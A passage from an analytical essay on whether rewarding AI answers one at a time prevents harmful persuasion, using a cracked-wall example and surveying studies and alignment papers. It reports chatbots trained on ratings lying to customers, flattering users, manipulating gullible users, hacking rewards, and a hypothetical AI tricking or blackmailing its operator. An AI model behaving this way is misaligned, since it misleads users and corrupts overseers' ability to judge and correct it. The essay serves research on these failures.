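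Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating the agents through different copies of the environment, so that one agent's investment benefits another. Rotation greatly reduced cooperation in the game, but it did not work well in a simulated news service, where each article the system recommended increased readers' interest in similar ones. Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further.

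People can also run an outer process of this kind by hand. OpenAI tests new models on a small share of users and looks at both their usage and their ratings. If a company releases whichever version people return to most, it selects for effects that build up over many answers, even if it trained every version one answer at a time. This selection is much weaker than in the experiments, because a company compares few versions and people make the final decision. Krueger and colleagues found that larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more common, so the concern grows if companies automate the process.

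### Whether a widespread bias is easier to catch

Defenders of short-sighted training can reply that a widespread bias is at least easier to find and remove than a rare one. If 60% of answers about cracks are false, an engineer who checks ten of them is almost certain to find a false one. If only 1% are false, the engineer has about a 90% chance of finding none. Because all the answers come from one policy, retraining it can fix them all at once. Unlike a simple bias, a coordinated plan might also include ways to hide the false answers from the engineer.

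The GPT-4o case partly supports this reply. The company noticed the fault within days of release and could restore an earlier version for everyone. But its tests before release had missed the fault, and users could see it in the model's tone, which wouldn't show them that an answer about foundations is false.

Smaller shifts take much more checking to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, a reviewer would need to check about 500 posts from each version of the model. For the rise in Llama's misrepresentation of products, from 2.28% to 2.60%, the reviewer would need to check about 36,000 pitches from each version. Across a million pitches, Llama's rise would still add 3,200 misleading ones.

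The choice of answers to check also matters. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often barely changed, and for the model that targeted 2% of users they did not change at all. The standard tests did not include the cues that set off that model's harmful behaviour, whereas a random sample of 500 conversations from its training setting would include about ten with gullible users.

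Retraining did not always work either. Harmful encouragement hardly fell when the team mixed safety examples into the training data, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of it. The models' scores on the standard tests still improved, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about completed bookings. But the assistant learned to talk users out of booking. For example, after it failed to get film festival tickets, it suggested that the user try a shorter film first to get used to subtitles. AI judges could recognise the blatant encouragement of drug use, but they sometimes missed this subtler manipulation.

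Checking more answers helps only if the reviewer can recognise a false one. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, raters approved between 48% and 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. A reviewer who knew no more than those raters could read thousands of answers about wall cracks and conclude that the model was doing well. To measure the bias, the developer would need engineers to inspect a sample of the walls.

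## What the asker does after rating the answer

The homeowner reads answer B and rates it 9 in less than a minute. The wall fails a year later. By then, training has long since used that rating, and the repair bill doesn't lower it.

The per-answer objective determines which events count towards the AI's reward, but it doesn't change the effects of a given answer on the world. Whether training makes the asker's losses after rating an answer more common depends on how those losses relate to the rating.

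### How later harm relates to the reward

Some later harm is incidental. Suppose two equally well-rated answers recommend different brands of filler, and one brand damages old plaster. Training doesn't favour either brand, so the damage stays about as common as it was with the starting model.

Other harm is correlated with high ratings. People like reassuring or decisive advice, such as "paint over it", and find it easy to act on. If the advice is wrong, the same quality that raised its rating also contributed to the harm. Training then makes this harm more common, even though the reward doesn't measure it.

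Training can also reward harm when the asker's harmful action raises the score. Suppose the homeowner rates the answer a month later, when the paint still looks fresh and they are pleased to have saved the engineer's fee. The AI scores higher if the homeowner paints over the crack, so training favours whatever wording gets them to do it.

The formula for the ideal result of training makes these differences exact. Let λ be 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty and stronger selection. When λ rises slightly, the probability of each answer changes at the rate

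dπ(a)/dλ = π(a) × (r(a) − average r)

Answers rated above average become more likely and the rest become less likely. Now let h(a) be the loss that answer a goes on to cause. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all answers gives the change in the average loss:

d(average h)/dλ = Cov(r, h)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when better-rated answers tend to cause larger losses and zero when ratings and losses are unrelated, as with the two brands of filler. Suppose half of a model's answers resemble A, with a rating of 0.6, and half resemble B, with a rating of 0.9 and an average loss €1,000 higher. The covariance is then 75, so raising λ from 0 to 1 adds about €75 to the average loss per answer.

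If the harm also earns reward, with some weight w, the reward becomes r + wh and the change becomes:

d(average h)/dλ = Cov(r, h) + w × Var(h)

The variance, Var(h), is positive whenever some answers do more harm than others. Training would therefore push the AI toward harmful answers even if people rated them no higher than the rest.

A per-answer objective sets w to zero only if the rating is final before the asker acts. It does not change the covariance. The covariance is negative when raters recognise careful advice and prefer it, and training on ratings then reduces harm.

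### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an extreme way to ensure that the rating comes first. In their setup, a human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer that runs the AI. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. An episode can include many exchanges, but the AI maximises only the rewards from the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining rewards are set to 0.

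The AI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't do anything there until the door opens. By then, the episode's rewards are final. Money or influence gained outside would come too late to raise them, so the AI has no control incentive over the outside world. It still has one over what the operator believes while the door is shut.

Cohen and colleagues warn that this causal picture doesn't settle how the AI will behave, because the AI has to learn how its rewards arise. It might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. The two ideas predict the same rewards as long as nobody has altered the memory. An AI that wrongly believed its reward was the stored number might trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting some process that changes that number.

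To prevent this, the design favours explanations that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Tracking both the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone. Cohen and colleagues prove that the AI eventually settles for good on explanations in which outside events can't affect its current rewards, with a probability that approaches 1 as this preference grows stronger. The proof assumes that the harmful explanations need more memory and that the correct explanation is among those the AI considers. It puts no limit on how long the AI takes to become safe, and the algorithm needs far too much computing power to run.

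The guarantee covers the AI's incentives, but the operator leaves remembering what they read. The paper acknowledges that the AI has an incentive to give a convincing solution, and that the reward favours a correct one only as far as the operator can tell that it is correct. It also acknowledges that the operator may unknowingly act as the AI's agent outside.

Cohen and colleagues don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people can learn from it. If a solution proves faulty, a better-informed team can enter the room, hear a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument against it. They worry more about blackmail, in which the AI threatens damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. They argue that the operator can defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving.

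Both replies suit a research proposal, which a team can study for months before using it. They suit the homeowner less well, who would read answer B in the sealed room, give it a 9, then leave and drive to the paint shop. Doing nothing wouldn't help either, since a wall with moving foundations gets worse if left untreated.

### Answers that make themselves true

A developer who wants to reward correct answers, not just convincing ones, could wait and score each answer against what happens. But people may have acted on the answer by then, and their actions can make it come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an Oracle whose prediction that a stock will rise leads investors to bid up the price. They recommend asking such an Oracle only questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

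Their simulation of company profits shows how accuracy can reward influence. A published forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If F is the undisturbed profit, a forecast f comes exactly true when

f = 0.7F + 0.6f, so f = 1.75F

A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earns 10.5 if the Oracle forecasts 10.5. An Oracle scored on its published forecasts would learn to give that inflated figure, and its forecasts would always be correct.

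This equation has one solution, but others have several. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and bring the bank down, while a forecast that it will survive may keep them calm, so either forecast could come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that choosing among several self-consistent answers is itself an act, and that requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the Oracle should choose.

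Warnings have the opposite problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm. If an Oracle warns that a wall will fail and the homeowner has it repaired, the prediction turns out false, and scoring it against the outcome would penalize the Oracle for giving the most useful answer.

Armstrong's counterfactual Oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, avoids both problems. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this setup as two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy. The Oracle can warn that the wall will fail because, in that copy, nobody reads the warning and so nobody repairs the wall.

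When the system hides an answer, the design forbids anyone from asking a second Oracle the same question, because the second answer could influence the outcome and the first Oracle might anticipate this. In practice, a homeowner whose answer never arrived would probably break this rule by asking another chatbot.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* raises a more basic objection. The answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, which is no longer the real world once someone does. In the simulation, the counterfactual Oracle had no incentive to raise the companies' profits, but its published forecasts still raised them as a side effect.

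This kind of scoring doesn't carry over directly to approval ratings, because a hidden answer has no reader to approve of it. A developer could show the answer to a paid rater and hide it from the asker, which would keep the asker's actions out of the reward, but an immediate rating already does that. A paid rater who finds answer B convincing will still give it a 9, whether or not a homeowner sees it.

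### Whether people act on what they read

A change of belief does the homeowner no harm until it affects what they do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, measured both beliefs and actions in 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. Others read cards instead. Both the model and the cards argued for one side.

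Participants could then take two actions, which depended on the topic. On policy, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment to a campaign group. On finance, they could ask to speak to a professional adviser and invest a bonus. On health, they could ask for a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only afterwards.

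The table compares the cards with a version of the model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. The percentages come from the study's published counts.

| Outcome | Read cards | Talked with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31.5% | 45.7% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% |
| Policy: donated | 12.1% | 14.6% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35.2% | 62.3% |
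| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% |
| Health: changed sides | 46.3% | 40.7% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% |

(The rows on changing sides include only people who began on the side that the AI or the cards opposed.)

The conversation changed people's actions much less than their beliefs. On finance, it raised the share who changed sides by 27 percentage points but the share who invested by only 8. Signing a petition and investing were the only actions that rose significantly. Participants were offered a petition that matched their final view, so someone who resisted the AI could sign one for the other side. The figures therefore measure how ready people were to act, not simply how often they did what the AI argued for.

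In another version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, it used them in 30.3% of its replies instead of 8.8%, but none of the six actions became significantly more common. A developer who removed only the openly manipulative answers might therefore prevent little of the later harm.

A single written recommendation can also change decisions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. The participants read either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI and could then revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation put 40 percentage points more of the balance in risky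 products than the other, the final portfolios would differ by about 15 points. No real money was at stake, and the two groups' portfolios had similar expected returns for the risk they carried.

Outside the laboratory, people often report doing what an AI advised. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships reported following its advice. But so did 59.5% of a control group who had talked about their hobbies, which suggests that some of the advice was very easy to follow. The advice was mostly sound, and the researchers filtered out the few harmful replies, so we can't infer from the trial how often people would follow bad advice. Following the AI's personal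 advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies.

In one recent experiment, participants rated an AI's advice highly, but it had no detectable effect on what they did. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Participants found advice from ChatGPT-5.5 much more convincing and trustworthy than advice from another person. They pledged £25.80 on average after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be chance, but the results are also compatible with the AI lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

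The AI affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This may explain why it changed so little, since people tend to carry out plans that others approve of. Approving a bad plan can still do harm. A homeowner who already means to ignore the crack will ignore it after reading answer B, but the harm would show up only in a comparison with homeowners who read answer A, not with those who got no advice.

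### Whether people prefer the advice that harms them

Correlated harm requires the same feature of an answer to raise its rating and worsen what follows. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this with conflicts between people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which others had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with that judgement.

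Participants rated the flattering response 9% higher in quality, but it left them 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When another 800 people discussed real conflicts from their own lives in eight-round chats, the flattering model again received 9% higher ratings and reduced willingness to make repairs by 10%. Because the researchers assigned the responses at random, the flattery caused both changes. The covariance between rating and harm was therefore positive here, at least for harm measured as intentions, since Cheng and colleagues didn't observe whether anyone apologised.

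Real conversations also provide evidence about what people do. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs of what they call disempowerment, in which an AI leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own or act against their values.

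Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. At those rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 cases of false belief and 18,000 of action against the user's values. Some users sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or lost money. The true rates are probably higher, because people who act on bad advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

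Sharma and colleagues also compared these signs with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. A rating can reflect a bad outcome if the user has recognised it before rating, but most users who adopted false beliefs never recognised that they had.

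These comparisons don't show that the harmful content caused the high ratings, since nobody saw how the same users would have rated a better answer. In a more reassuring test, the team used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering advice. The share of chosen responses that were disempowering changed little as the number of candidates grew. Developers can apparently remove much of the correlation found in raw user ratings, although this reward model didn't select against disempowering responses.

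### Second thoughts and second opinions

Defenders of rewarding one answer at a time can point out that an answer is only one influence on a decision. Askers talk to friends, search elsewhere and change their minds, and most everyday decisions are easy to reverse. The pension experiment fits this view, since nearly two-thirds of the difference between the recommendations did not show up in the portfolios. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and co-authors in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

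This is a good defence when people decide slowly, talk to others and can easily undo the decision, such as how to divide a pension that they can rebalance next year. It is weaker against persuasive false answers, because training selects them for seeming well justified.

It also fails for decisions that people can't undo, such as having an operation, signing a contract or sending an angry message. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear sign that people take more care with these. They scored advice by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. Participants reported following more than 60% of the advice with high or very high scores, and the rate didn't differ reliably from that for minor suggestions.

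The defence also doesn't help much when the answer discourages the asker from checking. According to Answer B, the crack is cosmetic, which gives the homeowner a reason not to pay an engineer. In the DeepMind study, talking with the AI didn't make people less likely to ask for a professional adviser, but only about a fifth asked for one. If a fifth of homeowners consulted an engineer and the engineer always caught the mistake, four-fifths of the losses would remain.

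A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from the same source, since a neighbour who asks the same chatbot may well get the same wrong answer. Some people have nobody to ask. Sharma and colleagues estimate that in about a quarter of conversations where users relied heavily on Claude, the users' other sources of support had collapsed.

Harm from inaction is especially hard to reverse in time. A person who buys something on bad advice has a receipt and a return deadline. The homeowner who doesn't call an engineer has neither, and the fresh paint hides the crack that might have changed their mind. A patient who reads that a lump is harmless, or a tenant who reads that an eviction notice can wait, can also change course until treatment would no longer work or the deadline passes, but nothing prompts them to.

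## Whether discovered errors make persuasion limit itself

Sometimes the crack comes back through the paint, an engineer looks at it, and the homeowner learns that answer B was wrong. Defenders of rewarding one answer at a time can argue that this happens often enough to matter, since people give low ratings to answers they find out are false, and training then makes false answers rarer.

This argument works only if the error becomes apparent, the asker traces it to the answer, the complaint reaches training, and training then changes the policy. Jones and colleagues give reasons to doubt the first two steps. People mostly ask an AI about things they don't know, so they will have trouble spotting a mistake. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may arrive late, and a failed job application has many possible causes. Some historical, personal and political questions never get a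 clear answer. The homeowner's wall takes a year to fail, and by then the homeowner may blame the builder or a dry summer.

The third link depends on how the developer collects ratings. The thumbs-down button is beside an answer the homeowner read a year ago, and few people would go back to find it. The fourth link is more dependable because training does respond to ratings, but a few complaints about cracks may not outweigh thousands of high ratings for reassuring answers.

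### How often people must find out

Suppose answer A always gets 6 and answer B gets 9 from homeowners who never discover the error. If discovery cuts B's recorded rating to 1, and d is the share of cases in which homeowners discover the error and report it, B's average rating is

9(1 − d) + 1 × d = 9 − 8d

B loses its advantage when this falls below 6, which happens when d is above 37.5%. If the first three links are equally reliable, each must hold more than 72% of the time, because 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72 is about 0.37. If angry homeowners give B a 5 instead of a 1, d must be above 75%.

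This assumes that B is wrong every time. A model that sees only a short description may give everyone the same reassurance, and most of those cracks may be harmless. If one wall in ten is moving, and every affected homeowner finds out and complains, reassurance still averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, well above 6. But it could be much worse advice. If missing a moving foundation costs €30,000 and an engineer's visit costs €300, reassurance costs an average of €3,000 per homeowner, ten times as much as the visit. The ratings don't reflect this difference because a ten-point scale can't show how large the rare loss is.

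All of this also assumes the rating can still change. If it is final as soon as the homeowner has read the answer, B keeps its 9 no matter how many people later discover the error.

Rewarding each answer separately therefore removes the penalty for being found out as well as the reward for long schemes. Suppose a homeowner asks three questions, and later ratings count with a discount factor of 0.9. If the AI starts with a careful answer, all three answers get 6, for a total of 16.26. If it starts with answer B, that answer gets 9, but the homeowner discovers the error before the second question and rates the next two answers 3. The total is then 9 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 14.13, so the long-horizon objective favours the careful answer. The per-answer objective counts only the first rating, so it favours B. Counting later ratings penalises losing trust, but it also rewards gaining trust by any means,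 as in the first section's example, where the long-horizon objective favoured an answer that won trust in order to exploit it.

### Whether people become harder to persuade

People might also learn from experience to doubt an AI, which would make its false answers less convincing before anyone rates them. Jones and colleagues tested this in their third experiment. Students discussed four questions with an AI that was either always right or always wrong. The AI then argued against a correct answer that students had given with 95% confidence on average.

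| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Being told the correct answers made a large difference. Without them, the AI's record had no clear effect, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. An earlier experiment without feedback gave the same result on questions that students were unsure about. An AI that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of the students, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. The students rated the first AI as wrong somewhat more often, but they followed it just as readily.

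Liu and colleagues found more evidence of learning. Claude became less persuasive over repeated questions in their quiz, while human persuaders did not. The team links the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. The quiz takers also knew more about their questions than the students who were unsure of theirs, so they had a better chance of catching a false argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues also consider whether people may come to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, which would limit persuasion. They judge the evidence for this to be weak so far, because studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. In their 2026 experiments, participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. They leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the AI's effect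 or make it grow.

A newer dataset could help answer that. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) recorded 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with the same model about the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants reported how much it had changed their opinion. A decline in reported opinion change over the four weeks would be hard to interpret, however, because people might have grown more sceptical or might already have changed their minds as much as they were going to. The dataset also covers only people who completed all four sessions, out of 2,644 who registered, and those who came to distrust the AI may have been more likely to drop out.

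The effect on training also depends on who learns from the errors. If homeowners grow wary but the developer pays other people to rate the answers, the homeowners' experience never affects the reward.

### Showing raters what happens next

One remedy is to let raters see the consequences of an answer before they score it. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm to collect better ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, use simulated consequences instead. An AI model plays the user, reads the chatbot's advice and makes a decision. A simulator then generates the outcome, and the rater sees it before scoring the advice.

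The idea is to separate the rater's score from a prediction that the answer may have distorted. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating are:

Immediate rating = Σ b(s | a) × U(s, a)

Hindsight rating = Σ P(s) × U(s, a)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a harmless crack or a moving foundation, and U(s, a) is how well things turn out in that state for someone who has read answer a. The rater's belief after reading the answer is b(s | a), and P(s) is the simulator's estimate, made without seeing the answer, so a persuasive answer can change b but not P. If painting over the crack is worth 9 when the crack is harmless and 1 when it isn't, a homeowner who fully believes answer B gives it a 9. If the simulator estimates a 50% chance that the foundation is moving, the average falls to 5, below answer A's score.

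The team tested this mainly in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell, until the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. For example, the chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had the 8K resolution a customer required when none of them did. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and real value rose.

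Language models gave all the ratings used in training, but the team then tried two of the resulting chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the customer's decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
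| Regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most when a rating is final as soon as it is given. Before people knew the outcome, they were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so a developer could hardly have used their ratings to tell which chatbot was misleading them.

Consequences are easy to simulate in a shop, because the simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. For the wall, it would have to predict what the foundations will do, and if it underestimates the risk from cracks, training will favour advice that works out well only in the simulation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. The simulation would also have to cover what happens when people don't act. In the study with real people, those who bought nothing received no further information,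 so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would not have lowered their satisfaction. The homeowner who never calls an engineer is in a similar position. Even a perfect simulator doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters, since reassurance that is wrong one time in ten would still average 8.2.

### What outcomes bring back

Farquhar and colleagues agree that this proposal addresses sycophancy, which is a single-step hack, but they are more worried about multi-step hacks. In one of their experiments, reward hacking returned once approval depended on outcomes, even though the training was still short-sighted. They conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the rater, not on what happens afterwards.

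They describe six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to riskiest. In the safest, the rater predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only of actions that would help them do so. In the second, the rater predicts how useful an action will be if the AI carries on. The fourth and fifth use simulated outcomes, which are safer than real ones in one respect, because the AI gains nothing from exploiting parts of reality that the simulator leaves out. In the riskiest, the rater waits for the real result and scores every action by it, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning and loses the benefit of short-sightedness.

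A question-answering AI that gives one answer has no later answers to coordinate with, but the asker's actions can serve a similar purpose. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an AI scored on simulated outcomes has an incentive to nudge the simulated person towards whatever completes the hack. With a real delayed rating, the AI has a control incentive over everything the homeowner does and notices before scoring the answer. A longer delay exposes more errors but also gives the AI more to influence.

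Delaying the rating can also favour errors that are hard to find. Suppose two false answers both get 9 at first. In one, the AI tells the homeowner to leave the crack bare because it is harmless, and 60% of those affected later discover and report the error. In the other, it tells them to paint over the crack, and only 20% discover and report the error because the paint hides it. If the rating is delayed and falls to 1 when the error is discovered, the first answer averages 4.2 and the second 7.4. The careful answer gets 6, so training would drop the first false answer but still favour the second.

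Ngo's debate with Shah produced a related compromise. Ngo objected that it is hard to judge an action before seeing any of its effects. If an AI sends an email, the reply often shows whether sending it was a good idea. Shah suggested letting all the actions play out and then rating each one separately. Ngo called this semi-myopia, because the training algorithm still uses one rating at a time but the rater has seen everything that followed. He thought it would make capable AI systems easier to train but leave the rater more open to manipulation. If a series of actions misleads the rater into thinking that the final result is wonderful, the rater will give a higher rating to every action that led there, much as ordinary long-horizon training would reward them all.

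Rated immediately, the trust-winning answer from the first section gets 5 and loses to an ordinary answer rated 6. Under semi-myopia, the rating comes later, and a rater who was delighted with the next two answers may give the first one a 9 as well. The objective still counts only one rating per answer, but that rating now includes credit for the trust the answer built. Shah accepted that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should collect the rating before that many have passed.

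### Raters who know better

Developers can also try to catch the error at the moment of rating, without using outcomes. An engineer reading answer B knows at once that nobody could rule out movement from the description. Suppose engineers give answer B a 1 and answer A an 8, while other raters give them 9 and 6 as before. If engineers supply a share e of the ratings, B averages 9 − 8e and A averages 6 + 2e, so A scores higher once e is above 30%. This works even though disasters are rare, because the engineer marks B down for its unjustified certainty whether or not this particular wall is moving.

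Jones and colleagues provide some support for using knowledgeable raters. In the first conversation of their first two experiments, when the AI disagreed with students who felt very sure of their answer, it persuaded 84% of them when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Their knowledge gave them some protection, but far from complete protection. Relying on knowledgeable raters requires experts on every subject people ask about, and it stops working when the AI's errors are too subtle for those experts.

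Bringing in new raters because they haven't built up trust in the model seems less promising. Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in the AI was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of its errors. Replacing experienced raters may therefore remove the people who have learned to be careful.

Developers could keep the same raters and regularly tell them which answers were false. The experiments with feedback suggest that this would make raters more sceptical, but possibly indiscriminately. Feedback also seemed to work when an AI that was always wrong gave its answer without an argument. The AI persuaded 16% of students who got no feedback and 6% of those who did. The students who got feedback had learned that the AI was unreliable, which needn't help them recognise a bad argument. A rater who distrusts everything the model writes also marks down its true answers.

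If raters learn to recognise a trick, training stops rewarding it, but the model may learn another. Farquhar and colleagues call the usual cycle of noticing a fault and changing the reward "patching", and compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. After raters learn to mark down answers that sound certain about cracks, for example, the model might learn to mention an engineer in passing while still reassuring the homeowner. For current systems, the team still recommends trying better monitoring before their own method, because developers can probably detect and patch reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm. They expect this approach to fail as AI systems become more capable.

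### When no single answer matters much

Patching may be good enough if the damage between patches is small. Christiano developed a version of this idea in 2021 in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The AI may behave badly for a while when it gets new kinds of questions, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious.

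To make this precise, Christiano compares the AI with an aligned model, meaning one that does what people want. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of everything that follows if the AI gives output y at step t and behaves as the aligned model would from then on. If yₜ is the AI's actual output and yₜ* is the aligned model's, then

Total loss = Σ [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

The total is just the sum of the losses at each step, so training can reduce it by improving one decision at a time, without planning ahead. This is a point in favour of short-sighted training. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss over T steps within some constant multiple of

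ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost and k is the delay, in steps, before the AI can learn from a decision. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Mathematicians can prove a limit of this form for simple models. They can't generally prove it for neural networks, but Christiano expected something similar to hold.

A longer delay in discovering errors greatly weakens the limit. The worst possible loss is ρT, so if the constant is 1, the limit is a fraction k/√T of that loss. As an illustration, each month's answers about cracks can count as one decision. If errors reach training after one month, k is 1, and after two years the limit is about 20% of the worst possible loss. If they reach it after a year, as with the homeowner's wall, k is 12. The limit is then no lower than the worst possible loss for the first 12 years,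 and takes 288 years to fall to 20% of it. The real loss could be much smaller, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

The argument also assumes that the training objective is good. Christiano focused on low-stakes settings because they isolate the problem of finding such an objective. He acknowledged that nobody can calculate the true values of U, partly because the relevant facts may take years to emerge. An immediate approval rating is a flawed substitute for those values. If raters give answer B a 9, retraining every week on new ratings produces more answers like B, faster. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update within days because the flattery was obvious to users, so the correction didn't depend on the ratings that had caused the problem.

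A later comment on Christiano's post argues that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes version of alignment. That is plausible for tasks where errors show up quickly and people can recognise them, such as when code fails to run. It is less plausible when raters approve of wrong answers, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

An answer is high-stakes if acting on it can cause a large, irreversible loss, as with a missed cancer or a collapsed building. A minor error can also become high-stakes if the model repeats it to millions of people before anyone notices, because the small losses add up before the model is retrained. Answers are also high-stakes if they damage the correction process, for example by convincing the people who check the model that nothing is wrong. Christiano warned that even a world in which every decision is low-stakes could be dangerous, because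 things could get worse through many small steps that people don't understand.

Whether an answer is low-stakes also depends on who bears the loss. For a developer whose model answers a million questions about cracks in houses, one ruined house barely changes the average outcome, and the next version of the model may give better advice. But the homeowner's loss is large, and retraining the model won't undo it.
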